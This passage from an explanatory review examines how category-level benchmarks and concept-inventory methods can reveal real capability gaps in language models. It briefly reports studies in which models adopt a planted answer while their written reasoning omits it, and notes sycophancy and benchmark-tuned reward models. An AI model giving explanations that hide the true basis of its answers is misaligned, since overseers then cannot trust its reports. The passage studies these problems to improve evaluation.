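2. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings end up close together.
3. A clustering program splits the questions into two to ten groups of similar skills, using the number that separates them best. It then splits each group again in the same way, down to single questions.
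4. The language model names each group by summarising the skills inside it.

The program then looks for branches where the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 12 of a branch's 30 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low only about 2% of the time, so the branch counts as weak. Before reporting the branch, the program checks its larger sub-branches. If algebra is weak only because of abstract algebra, the program reports abstract algebra instead.

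The threshold is the same for every branch, however hard the questions are, so a branch of very hard problems will appear on the list even if the model does exactly as well on it as its total score would predict. Zeng and colleagues also don't correct for running many tests at once, and suggest adjusting the threshold instead.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of 35 mathematical abilities, of which 22 are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 are ways of thinking, such as diagnosing errors. A language model marks which abilities each question requires, producing a Q-matrix like those for the Force Concept Inventory. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and checked a tenth of the markings.

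Zhang and colleagues then gave 41 language models three sets of questions, from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH. Their statistical model gives each language model a number between 0 and 1 for each ability. For every ability a question requires, it subtracts the question's difficulty from the language model's number and multiplies the result by the question's discrimination. For example, if a question with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1 needs algebra and counting, a language model with 0.8 in algebra and 0.4 in counting gets 0.3 and −0.1. A small neural network turns these results into the probability of a right answer, which never falls when an ability rises.

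Some of the markings look doubtful. No question is marked as testing the ability to carry out "algorithms or computational steps accurately", although the three sets contain 2,599 mathematics problems and most of them need some calculation. Yet 62% of the problems are marked as requiring combining ideas and judging solutions. The ability to design a procedure for a new problem also has no questions, so the data can cover at most 33 of the 35 abilities.

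Bohacek and colleagues take their categories from a language model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe that activity as a mixture of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature responds to certain kinds of text, and a language model labels the feature based on that text. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has more than 45,000 features, which the researchers call concepts.

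To score a concept, they first measure how strongly each question activates it, averaged over the question's length. They then average the model's results, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept more:

concept score = sum of (result × activation) / sum of activations

Suppose three questions activate a concept about time at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its plain average is 67%, but its score for the concept is (0.3 + 0.1) / 1.0 = 40%. The concept's overall score is the average of its scores on all the benchmarks that activate it, with each benchmark counted equally.

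The same activations show which concepts a benchmark leaves out. Across ten benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues found 314 concepts that were missing entirely, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Discussions of English Premier League football were among the concepts with the most coverage. They also found little on compilers or computer security in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software. This is consistent with the benchmark's sources, since none of the twelve software projects behind it is a compiler or a security tool.

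The low concept scores are harder to trust than the coverage results. A question can activate a concept without testing it, as the football example suggests. One of Llama's lowest-scoring concepts was adjusting the contrast of images, although this version of Llama can't process images. Text about photo editing had activated the concept. Another was the addition sign, which appears in both easy sums and very hard problems. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this "hard-question confound" and leave correcting for difficulty to future work.

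Concepts about keeping professional boundaries are among the lowest-scoring, but they are also among the least covered, so their scores may come from weak activations in a few questions that test something else.

### Weaknesses on new questions

Zeng and colleagues did the most to check whether the weaknesses they found were real. They built the tree from one part of a benchmark and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy on the new questions from weak branches was generally below the threshold, as expected if the weaknesses were not due to chance. Weak branches found in MATH also predicted low accuracy on CollegeMath, a different benchmark. This rules out chance as the explanation, but the weak branches may simply cover harder topics, since a topic that is hard in one benchmark is often hard in another.

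The EvalTree researchers also tested their method on simulated results, because nobody knows a real model's full list of weaknesses. They chose ten skills for each of two benchmarks and generated results for an imaginary model that tended to do worse on those skills. EvalTree usually identified these skills more accurately than two earlier methods. The simulation couldn't show whether EvalTree would wrongly label a hard topic as a weakness, because the low scores came from the planted weaknesses.

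In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at its weak branches, and another on the same number of problems aimed at mathematics in general. The first improved 2.5 times as much on MATH. This is useful to developers whatever caused the low scores. But it doesn't prove that the model had lacked particular skills, because a model also has more room to improve on topics that are simply hard.

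Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the questions each time. The standard deviation of the concept scores across runs was only 0.014. This makes the scores look more precise than they are, because any two runs shared most of their questions. With a completely new set of questions each time, the standard deviation of a simple average would be about twice as large. That is still small, but a concept that appears mainly in hard questions would get a low score every time.

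In a second check, removing questions linked to the lowest-scoring concepts raised the typical concept score, and removing those linked to the highest-scoring ones lowered it. This follows almost directly from how the scores are calculated. Bohacek and colleagues also note that their method found weaknesses already known from earlier research, such as a tendency to flatter the user, but some matches are likely when there are tens of thousands of concepts to choose from.

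Zhang and colleagues estimated each ability separately on each of their three question sets. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in every set. For 14 of those, the models' rankings correlated above 0.5 between every pair of sets, and the median correlation was 0.66. However, the 41 models range widely in strength, from a tiny version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-5.1. A single general ability would make the stronger models rank higher on every ability in every set, so these correlations don't show that the abilities are distinct.

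### Predictions from a profile

If a profile of a model's abilities contains real information, it should help predict the model's answers to questions that weren't used to create the profile. Zhang and colleagues tested this by estimating a model's abilities from one set of questions and predicting its answers to another. Like Hardy and colleagues, they used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the predictions scored between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the model and the pair of question sets.

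Zhang and colleagues compared the profile's predictions with predictions from each model's total score and from a single general ability, both of which scored exactly 0.5. But this comparison was certain to favour the profile. They assumed that all new questions were equally difficult, so the total score gave the same probability for every question and couldn't distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The profile's predictions could, because they used information about which abilities each question required.

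That information can be enough even when no model has a gap. Suppose half of a test is arithmetic, which every model gets 90% right, and the other half is proofs, which every model gets 30% right. A program that gives arithmetic questions a higher chance of success than proofs would have an AUC of 0.81, even though the models have identical abilities. Zhang and colleagues' results may also reflect which topics are hard for every model.

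A fair test would give predictions based on the total score the same advantage. One set of predictions would use a model's total and the average difficulty of each topic, and a second set would add the model's own topic scores. Any improvement would then come from the model's individual strengths and weaknesses. The closest comparison is Paquin and Jain's on MMLU, in which separate abilities for STEM and the other subjects barely improved the predictions. Narrower skills might improve them more, but none of the three methods described above has been tested this way.

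### Rankings on single competencies

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared category scores with totals more directly in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They created benchmarks from textbooks, treating each chapter or group of related chapters as a competency. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out a chain of solution steps from a chapter, then wrote a question that required those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the result. This produced 970 questions on machine learning, 685 on corporate finance and 199 on personal finance, for about $515 in total. Human experts found errors in three of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning answers and in none of the 102 finance answers they checked.

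Islam and colleagues tested six commercial and six open models. For each competency, they calculated how closely the ranking of the six models matched their ranking by average score. Many of the correlations were below 1, so the researchers concluded that competency scores contain information the average does not.

Chance could also have lowered these correlations. There are about 34 questions per competency in corporate finance and 18 in personal finance, so a few lucky answers can change the order of two similar models. The last column of the table, added here, estimates what the correlation would be if each model were equally good at every competency and only chance lowered it.

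| Benchmark | Models | Reported average correlation | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | Commercial | 0.84 | about 0.9 |
| Corporate finance | Open | 0.70 | about 0.7 |
| Personal finance | Commercial | 0.80 | about 0.8 |
| Personal finance | Open | 0.64 | about 0.5 |

Only the commercial models in corporate finance had a lower correlation than expected, and the difference is small. The estimates assume that models make mistakes independently, but models tend to miss the same questions, so chance would change the rankings somewhat less than estimated. Even so, chance could explain most of the differences between the rankings.

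One of Islam and colleagues' own examples is no stronger. They point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 do equally well on recommender systems but differ on online and sequential learning. Gemini got 17 of the 18 online learning questions right, and Claude got 13. These two models also had the highest averages on all three benchmarks, perhaps partly because they helped write and check the questions.

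The detailed results do contain a difference that chance can't explain. Qwen3-32B had the best average of the open models in personal finance, at about 50%, but got only one of 19 questions on debts and mortgages right. A smaller Qwen model and two DeepSeek models got none right. The questions are answerable, since GPT-4.1 mini got 16 right, and general difficulty doesn't explain the failures, since Gemma 3 12B got six right despite having the lowest average of all.

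This is the kind of failure that an average hides, but its cause is unclear. Each question has five options, so blind guessing would earn about four right answers. The four models may have repeatedly made the same mistake and chosen a wrong option that matched it, as many students do on the Force Concept Inventory. They may also have failed to answer. Qwen3 and these DeepSeek models can reason at length, and a mortgage problem can involve a long calculation, so they may have reached a length limit before answering. A developer would have to read the responses before concluding that the models don't understand mortgages.

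### Low scores caused by the scoring

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) describes a method that groups tasks by which models fail them instead of by their content. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and the results of 18 models. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed and used a clustering program to sort them into 25 groups. To test this grouping, he left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted which groups the missing model would mostly fail.

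The predictions based on the most similar remaining model's results had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for predictions based on what most models did. This majority baseline is a better comparison than Zhang and colleagues' because it already reflects which groups are hard for models in general. But the most similar model probably also has a similar total score, and the 18 models' pass rates ranged from 5 to 77%, so the improvement could come from matching a model's general level rather than its particular weaknesses.

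Saban also found that choosing test questions from every group gives a quick estimate of where a new model is weak. With 50 questions, the estimated order of its weak groups had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for questions spread evenly over the benchmarks. With 100 questions, choosing from every group no longer had an advantage (0.74 against 0.76).

A bigger problem is that many of the failures look like scoring errors. According to Saban's figures, all four leading models failed 453 of the 500 MBPP tasks but only four of the 164 HumanEval tasks, even though both benchmarks ask for short computer programs. All four also failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions, although models of that generation usually get about nine in ten right. Together, these MBPP and MMLU failures make up 65% of the tasks Saban analysed.

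Results on a group of questions about business governance make a scoring error even more likely. The four leading models failed 93 to 100% of these questions, while Llama 3 70B, a much older model, failed only 7%. Llama's results came from a public leaderboard, but Saban's own program scored the leading models. A fault in that program would also produce the groups that mix MMLU's factual questions with MBPP's programming tasks, which Saban takes as evidence of shared weaknesses.

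Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. They used EvalTree to rank 64 models on each branch of skills. In a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model. Every model faced the same kinds of request, so hard questions don't explain the low rank. The researchers read the requests and found that many asked for toxic content. GPT-4 tended to refuse, and voters often preferred the models that complied. Its low rank therefore reflected the voters' preferences, not the weakness in ethical communication that the branch's name suggested.

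## What a category test needs in order to detect a gap

A low category score can come from a missing competence, or from hard questions, bad luck, a wrong answer key or a misread picture. A test meant to reveal gaps has to rule out these other explanations. Physics teachers worked out how to do much of this with students, mainly by asking them to explain their answers.

### How physicists build a concept inventory

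*Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2014) describes how researchers usually develop such a test. They first collect students' ideas about a topic through interviews or open written questions and look for recurring mistakes. They write questions whose wrong options express those mistakes in the students' own words. They then try the questions on other students, usually asking them to explain each choice, and on physicists, who check the answers and judge whether the concepts matter. After revising the test, they give it to large numbers of students at several institutions, analyse the results and revise it again.

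Halloun and Hestenes followed most of these steps for the Mechanics Diagnostic. Early versions asked for written answers, and they used the most common misconceptions in those answers as the wrong options in the multiple-choice version. Interviews with 22 students confirmed that the students understood the questions and the options. The researchers also checked the answers of 31 students with A grades for mistakes caused by confusing wording, and found none.

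Interviews can also show that a question doesn't work. Hestenes and colleagues dropped two questions from the Force Concept Inventory because people misread them more often than not, usually by overlooking small words such as prepositions. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 students, they gave right answers for wrong reasons much more often than they gave wrong answers despite understanding the concept. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treated all but the highest scores as an upper limit on what a student understands.

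Interviews take a lot of time. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes 26 one-hour interviews held just to find misconceptions. Its authors now recommend a simpler way to find wrong options, by giving students the questions without options and collecting what they write. They still used interviews to check whether students chose the right answer for the right reason.

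The choice of distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, limits which mistakes a test can find. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, gave 238 students four questions from the Inventory, two with options and two without. On three of the questions, the share of right answers differed by at most 7 percentage points between the two formats. But on one of those three, the most common mistake among students answering in their own words, made by 28%, was missing from the options. No students chose one of the wrong options that the question did include. The Inventory was about ten years old by then, and these students may have differed from those its writers had interviewed.

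Language models differ from those students far more. Someone writing distractors for models should first ask several models open questions, then use the wrong answers that recur as options.

### What can replace the interview

A model can explain its answers too, and many models write out their reasoning before answering, but an explanation can sound right and still be misleading. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) quotes a warning by the physicists Bao and Redish that students can use an expert's terms with a different understanding. An interviewer can reveal the difference by asking further questions. A model's explanation has the additional problem that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

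*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model's internal activity worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while another part did a more exact calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

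In another experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its explanations only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can overstate the problem. Even so, a tester who read only the explanations would often have missed why the model chose its answer.

A tester can learn more from a model's written reasoning when the answer is wrong than when it is right. For *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step mattered. They cut the reasoning off just before and just after the step, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, including a step where the model found a sign error raised this rate from about 52% to 94%,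 while a similar-sounding step had no effect.

Du and colleagues then trained other models to recognise the important steps from the text alone. These models did about half as well as measurement noise allowed on wrong answers, but only 10 to 20% as well on right answers. Part of this difference may come from an easy clue, because the important step in wrong answers was often the one that stated the final answer. The main results also come from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

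Simple questions can also hide a gap. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved, inserted an error into one written step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but in 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error mattered much less than the task. When the researchers changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

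Concept inventories use simple questions, so a capable model's written steps probably influence its answers least there. This makes it hard to interpret results such as those in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of three small models' right answers. Some of those answers may have been lucky, as with Swackhamer's students. For others, the model may have used sound reasoning that it didn't write down.

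For models, the best substitute for an interview is an experiment. The tester identifies a possible cause of the answer from the model's written reasoning, then changes only that cause to see whether the answer changes. Tufino and colleagues did this when they replaced the word "comoving".

The same approach would work for an example in *From Small to Large* (2026). Two Qwen models of different sizes gave equally fluent explanations for a medical question but chose different answers because they disagreed on one anatomical fact. A tester could supply the correct fact and rerun the question several times. If the smaller model then answers correctly every time, it probably lacked the fact. If not, the error in its explanation was not the cause of its wrong answer, or not the only cause.

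### Categories that match causes, in several formats

Each category should contain questions that are answered wrongly for the same reason. Mittal (2011), in *Developing a diagnostic e-module for testing conceptual understanding*, tries to achieve this by assigning each question to exactly one category. Mittal criticises an existing question that asks which of electric field, electric flux and charge are vectors (quantities with a direction) and offers five combinations as answers. A student who thinks that only flux is a vector won't find that combination and may pick another at random. Mittal would ask three true-or-false questions instead.

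A question about a single concept also requires other skills, such as reading the text, interpreting any picture and giving the answer in the required form. Bralin and Rebello's chapter scores became more informative once problems with pictures were scored separately from those without. Each category should therefore include questions with and without pictures, preferably the same questions in both formats.

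Multiple choice can create difficulties of its own. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) tests models on proverbs with multiple-choice questions whose right answer is always "none of the others". Models were better at completing a proverb than at choosing among the options, so a test that used only multiple choice would make them look ignorant of proverbs. It would also give full marks to a model that always chose the last option, "none of the others".

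*Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual assessment* (2014) describes an advanced physics test in which students give an answer and select every reason that supports it. This format would be easy to score for models too. But the researchers used interviews to check whether students picked reasons just because the wording resembled the question, and a model might also pick reasons that way.

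A tester can check the categories by removing the suspected cause of failure. If giving the model accurate descriptions of the pictures restores its scores on third-law questions and on every other topic with pictures, the low scores belong in a category for reading pictures. If only training or instruction on the third law helps, and it helps in every format, the original category was probably right.

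### Matched difficulty and repeated runs

Comparing two categories is only fair if a test-taker without a gap would do equally well on both. Small differences between questions can change scores a lot. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage. The passage lowered accuracy from 62% to 49%. If the questions on inflation contained such passages and those on trade did not, models would seem to have a gap in their knowledge of inflation.

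One solution is to write items in pairs that differ in only one respect. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares plausible and implausible sentences with equally complex grammar. At the third level of complexity, Claude without reasoning correctly answered 84% of the easy questions about plausible sentences and 67% of those about implausible sentences. Since the grammar was equally complex, the difference suggests the model relied partly on what usually happens in the world.

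Items can't be paired across different subjects, such as energy and momentum. Instead, the tester has to try the items on people or models that have shown in other ways that they understand both subjects, and adjust the items until those test-takers score about the same on each.

Each model should also answer every item several times. If a model has a 90% chance of getting an item right on each run, its chance of failing five times in a row is one in 100,000. Five failures therefore suggest a persistent problem with that item, but don't show its cause.

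Repeated answers can also help find faulty items. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers to each item from each of six models and ranked the models by overall performance. They then flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3 models, they flagged 8% of the items in MATH and 56% of those in GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark.

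A flag is a reason to read an item rather than delete it, because the result depends on the models used. For GSM8K, the flagged share was 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixture of families. Also, if a strong model lacks a concept that a weaker one has, the items that reveal this gap will be flagged too.

### How many items each category needs

Suppose a developer tests a model in 12 categories, and a model without gaps would get 90% right in each. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in any one category, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm across the whole test. With the Bonferroni correction, each category gets a significance threshold of 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042.

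The number of items per category is then approximately

n = [(2.87 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (0.9 − p)]²

where p is the model's true accuracy in the weak category. The number 2.87 is how many standard errors a score must lie from 90% to pass the threshold, counting deviations in both directions. The 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection.

For a drop to 60%, the two terms in the numerator are 2.87 × 0.3 = 0.86 and 0.84 × 0.49 = 0.41, which sum to 1.27. Dividing by the drop of 0.3 gives 4.24, and squaring that gives 18 items. For a drop to 80%, the sum is 1.20 and the drop is 0.1, so the same calculation gives about 143 items.

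| True accuracy in the weak category | Items per category | Items in 12 categories | Per category without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 216 | 11 |
| 70% | 39 | 468 | 24 |
| 80% | 143 | 1,716 | 85 |
| 85% | 538 | 6,456 | 316 |

A battery of a few hundred items can therefore find severe gaps but not moderate ones. The four questions on Newton's third law in the original Force Concept Inventory are far too few by this standard.

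The formula also slightly underestimates how many items a small test needs. With 18 items, the developer can raise an alarm only at 11 or fewer right answers, and a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores that low 63% of the time. An exact calculation gives 24 items, with an alarm at 16 or fewer right answers.

The 24 items have to be different, since 24 runs of one item would show only how the model handles that item. Different versions of one scenario provide more information than repeated runs, but less than items from separate scenarios. If the developer writes three versions of each scenario, and results on the versions correlate at 0.3, the category needs about 24 × 1.6 = 38 items.

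These results depend on the assumption that a model without a gap would score 90% in a category. If one category is harder than the developer thinks and such a model would score only 80% there, the chance of a false alarm in that category, with 24 items, rises from 0.2% to 9%.

### Seven right answers in a row

Mittal's rule for students is much simpler. The test covers symmetry and Gauss's law, which relates the electric field around a closed surface to the charge inside it. Students answer seven randomly chosen true-or-false questions from each category and must get all seven right. Someone who guesses has a 1/2⁷ = 1/128 chance of doing so, or less than 1%.

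The rule is good at preventing undeserved passes. A student with a true accuracy of 60% passes only 3% of the time. But a student with a true accuracy of 90% still fails 52% of the time, because the chance of getting all seven questions right is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Applied to the developer's 12 categories, the rule would report about six gaps in a model that is 90% accurate in every category and so has no gaps.

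For Mittal's purpose this is a minor problem. After failing, students study the topic again and take a new set of seven questions, repeating this until they pass, so a false alarm takes little of their time. A developer misled by a false alarm might spend weeks collecting training data to repair a gap that doesn't exist. Letting students retry also weakens the protection against guessing. A student who stays at 60% accuracy has a 43% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

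Mittal's test has a pool of about 650 questions, with at least 50 in each category, which keeps students from memorising the answers when they retake it. A pool like this would also be very useful for testing AI models.

### Keeping the items new

Madsen and colleagues advise physics teachers to protect their inventories by collecting every copy, never handing out the answers, and giving the test a dull name such as "mechanics survey" so that students don't look it up. Keeping items from a model is harder, because its training data may include anything that someone has put online. If the model has trained on the test items, its score can hide a gap.

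The safest approach is to write new items and keep them unpublished. The tester can also compare scores on published questions with scores on isomorphic ones, as Reid and Galloway did, but with many more than their five items.

However, a lower score on an isomorphic item does not prove contamination. Rebello and Zollman describe an experiment by Schecker and Gerdes in which 42 of 87 students said that a golf ball in flight has a force pushing it forward. When the question was about a football, 23 of those 42 left this force out. The students hadn't memorised anything, but the setting affected which idea they used. This is another reason to test each concept in several settings.

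Wrong answer keys offer another way to detect contamination. A model that has memorised a wrong key will reproduce its errors, but a model that works out its answers usually shouldn't. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong keys by finding items on which better models were more likely to be marked wrong. Another AI model judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys.

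One of the 114 models Land and Bikel tested agreed with the detected wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It was a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. They point out that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark without training on the items themselves. Hestenes and colleagues similarly told teachers in 1992 that when a whole class chooses the same wrong answer, someone may have taught to the test.

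### Predicting failures on new tasks

A category score is useful if it predicts how a model will do on tasks outside the test. Halloun and Hestenes checked this for students by using the Mechanics Diagnostic and a mathematics test to predict grades in one physics class, and 53% of their predictions were correct. Of the students with low combined scores, 95% finished with a low C or worse.

The two physicists recommended their tests for deciding which students needed a preparatory course, but a test that predicts well for most of a class can still be wrong about individual students. Madsen and colleagues advise against using concept inventories to place students, because a later study of the Force Concept Inventory found students who began with very low scores and still earned an A.

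Both findings concern total scores, so a category score needs its own check. The tester could take two groups of models with the same total score, only one of which scored low on the third law. The tester then gives both groups new tasks that require the third law but look nothing like the test, such as finding the mistake in an engineering report. If the low-scoring group fails more often than the other group on these tasks, but not on equally difficult tasks about other topics, the category score has revealed a gap that the total did not.

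Zeng and colleagues' check of weak branches on a second mathematics benchmark came close to this, but did not compare models with equal totals.

### Human tests or tests made for AI

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that scores on human tests mean something different for a language model than for a person. They compare using such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

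Their main technical argument concerns measurement invariance, which means that an item measures the same thing in both groups. They describe a test-taker's score on an item as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ (xi) is the ability or trait, λ (lambda) how strongly the item depends on it, α the item's baseline and ε chance. Comparing students with models requires α and λ to be the same for both. Suppose a question about the third law has a high λ for students, because they need the concept to answer it, but a λ near zero for models that have memorised it. Both may answer correctly, but only the students' answers are evidence of understanding.

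Sühr and colleagues' clearest example is a personality test scored from 1 to 5, on which people average between 2.9 and 3.7 depending on the trait. Half the statements count in reverse. A model that strongly agrees with everything, including both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", scores 3 and looks like an average person.

This objection is less serious for physics than for personality, because the right answer to a physics question doesn't depend on who is answering. A model that fails sound third-law questions can't do the physics they require, whatever the questions measure in students. The objection does apply when a tester infers a particular misconception or predicts other failures. Naylor and colleagues found that even students in different countries may not be comparable in this way on 14 of the Inventory's 30 questions.

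Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, recommend testing AI models with the standard methods of psychometrics, already used in tests for people. They say test developers should try out items before using them, check that the items in a test belong together, and watch for changes in results that suggest items have leaked. They also want benchmark developers to publish models' answers to every item, because total scores aren't enough for these checks.

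The two positions are closer than they look. Jiang and colleagues defend the methods behind human tests rather than the use of the tests. Sühr and colleagues accept that new tests for AI could build on those methods, and they would also accept an existing test if it were recalibrated for models. The physics results, especially those on the drone question, support borrowing the methods but replacing the distractors and categories.

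Jiang and colleagues suggest the standard method of treating an item as suspect if its results are only weakly related to the rest of the benchmark. A tester looking for gaps should read such items before removing them, because they may be the ones that reveal a gap.

### Missing categories and ageing items

A battery can reveal gaps only in the categories it contains. The developer in the example could write 12 excellent categories and still miss a competence that the model lacks, because none of them covers it. Open-ended searches for failures, such as the one that produced Blind-Spots-Bench, can suggest new categories, which need new items and the same checks as the others.

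Test items also become less useful over time. Developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and newer models may find them too easy. According to Jiang and colleagues, a benchmark for toxic language could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, but researchers were still using it after 2024. Training on a test's items can raise the score without closing the gap, as when BERT learned the sentence patterns in HANS but failed on related ones.

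A tester who wants to follow models over several years therefore needs many items. With 24 items in each of 12 categories, one version of the battery has 288 items, and five versions without repeats have 1,440. The versions also have to be equally difficult, or a model's score could fall just because the new questions are harder.
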